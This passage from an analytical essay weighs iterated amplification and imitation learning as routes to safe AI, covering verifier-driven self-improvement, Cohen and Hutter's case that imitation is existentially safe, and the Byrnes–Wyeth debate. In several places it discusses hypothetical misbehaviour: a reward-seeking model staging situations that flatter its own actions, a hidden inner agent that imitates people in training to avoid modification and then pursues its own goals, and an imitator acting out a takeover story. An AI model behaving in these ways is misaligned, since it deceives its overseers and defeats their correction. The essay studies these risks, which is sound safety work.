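Replacing imitation with a reward also gives up some of the safety that motivated the plan. The commenter who counted the team members considered IDA safe with imitation and unsafe with a reward. Another worried that a model rewarded for reasonable actions would create situations in which its actions looked especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat to be seen defeating it. One answer is to reward only short stretches of behaviour, so that setting up such a situation in advance isn't rewarded. That may well help, but it also discourages the long investigations in which people do much of their learning.

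### The loop as a learner

A better reply to Byrnes is that IDA changes the weights in every round, so the whole process could learn continually even if no single model does. Byrnes accepts that repeated retraining could count as continual learning, but in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* he credits any such learning to the code that assembles the data and runs the training, not to imitation.

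That is a fair description, but it doesn't count against IDA. AlphaZero's learning also comes from its outer loop, which includes imitation. Anthony and colleagues note that if the search stopped improving, the online version of their method would reduce to DAgger, in which a learner imitates a fixed expert. Whether IDA keeps learning therefore depends on whether amplification adds something new in each round.

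In games, the rules guarantee that good additions win. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* explains that expert iteration strengthens a training signal that already exists, whereas IDA has to build one up from solutions to smaller tasks. A commenter on Christiano's essay made a similar point. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than IDA in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

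Without a scoreboard, a loop can still improve if the system is better at checking answers than at producing them. Here is an invented example. A model gets a certain kind of problem right 20% of the time. It makes many attempts, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The model then trains to imitate the accepted answers. If it copies them perfectly, each round changes the odds of a right answer like this:

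$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3}$$

The success rate goes from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. So an unreliable checker can be good enough if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepted both equally often, the model would stay at 20%.

A model that checks its own answers may also accept its own mistakes. Suppose it gives the right answer 20% of the time, a persuasive wrong answer 20% of the time and an obviously wrong answer the rest of the time. If it accepts persuasive wrong answers as often as right ones, filtering removes only the obvious mistakes. After training on the answers that remain, the model is right half the time and persuasively wrong the other half, and further rounds don't change this. If the right answer needs an idea that the model never produces, even a perfect checker has no right answer to select.

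Results from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. Training loops with an outside check have made large gains. For example, DeepSeek's RL on problems with known answers raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. A model's own confidence was enough to choose answers for rehearsing old skills. But when the teacher in a self-distillation experiment drifted towards its student, performance collapsed, even though the system still received outside feedback. None of these systems relied entirely on its own judgment, so the experiments can't show how far a system could improve that way.

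IDA's loop is most likely to keep learning in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. But Christiano designed it for tasks where no such check exists. There, people and their helpers have to judge the pieces, which Ought's volunteers found hard.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give the most direct argument for using imitation at all. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitation learner should be a good one. By contrast, they consider RL agents that plan over long periods a real danger, because training pushes those agents to be as competent as possible rather than to act like humans.

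Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. One is that an imitator might start writing a story about an AI that takes over the world and then act it out. They reply that the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know a plan that works.

Another argument is that a hidden agent with its own goals might arise inside the network, imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its goals after release. They reply that the agent's only useful job during training would be to let the human-like answer through, which a fixed connection could do just as well. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent or turn it into something more useful. They admit that this reply isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

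Even if all six replies work, the argument covers less than IDA needs. It assumes that the imitation is good, but copies tend to be worst in situations no demonstrator encountered. After ten rounds of IDA, the target is a team of a thousand people, and nobody can look up how such a team normally behaves. A commenter on the Relay experiment also doubted that people are safe to scale up, arguing that most humans with massive power over the universe would probably destroy themselves by accident. The argument also doesn't cover today's leading language models, which have all had extensive RL.

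### Too weak or no longer covered

Wyeth's 2025 proposal tries to make the amplification step safe as well. In each round, a principal (at first a person) consults an advisor that is slightly smarter. Wyeth wants a mathematical framework showing that, in expectation, advice the principal chooses to hear won't harm it by its own values. Imitation learning then distils the advised principal into a model that can take part in the next round. One critic thought such a guarantee impractical because human values are too complicated to write down. Wyeth replied that nobody has to write them down if the proof holds whatever the principal's values are.

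Byrnes objects that this plan faces a dilemma. If the imitations can't learn continually, they are too weak to do what the human would have done. If the developers add a method of continual learning, the system becomes stronger, but it is no longer a pure imitator, so the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to it.

His example is a Pac-Man player that learns by copying people who were very nice to the ghosts. At first, it is nice to the ghosts too. Then its developers train it further with RL, using the game score as the reward. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player soon stops being nice to them.

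The example is a little contrived, because the score works directly against the habit the developers want to keep. RL on a model's own attempts tends to stay close to the original model, so habits that don't reduce reward might survive. In a powerful system, though, it would be hard to know in advance which good habits will reduce reward.

The dilemma also affects the advisor. Wyeth's protocol needs an advisor that is only slightly smarter than its principal. Developers can test for this if the advisor's abilities stay fixed. But Byrnes points out that nobody can know how good a continual learner will be at cybersecurity until it has spent a long time studying the subject, and it might then have new ideas while giving advice.

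Wyeth rejects the choice. He wants an agent that trains only by imitation but imitates people faithfully over longer periods, including the way they learn. He argues that systems become dangerous when they can cope with unfamiliar situations, and he sees no reason why imitation should reach that point much later than other methods. Byrnes gives a reason. If no human had ever played Go, nobody could build a Go player by imitation, but AlphaZero would work just as well.

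Byrnes then asked why Wyeth would need a protocol with many rounds if such imitation were possible. Developers could copy one competent adult, run a million copies at 100 times normal speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years (ten calendar years at that speed), since no human has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. Running the copies for shorter periods would avoid this but make them less capable, and he also wants a way to go beyond human ability.

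That answer is reasonable, but it brings back a milder form of the dilemma. An imitated learning process is useful because it reaches states that nobody demonstrated, but that also leaves no human behaviour to compare its later behaviour with. A copy that studies for a month probably stays close to what the person would have become. After a few centuries of study, its values could have changed as much as its knowledge, even if it perfectly imitated how that person would learn. Developers would have to choose how long to let it run, and each extension would trade some safety for ability.

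Regular inspection could make longer runs less risky. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a version of imitative amplification in which the person and their helpers examine the model whenever it changes. They would catch a change like the Pac-Man player's if they knew what to look for.

These precautions take time, and other developers may not wait. In 2019, a commenter on Christiano's essay considered building a generally intelligent agent with IDA if every distillation had to be supervised learning that people could trust. The commenter gave a 5% chance that this would take at most twice as long as building one without safety restrictions, and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long.
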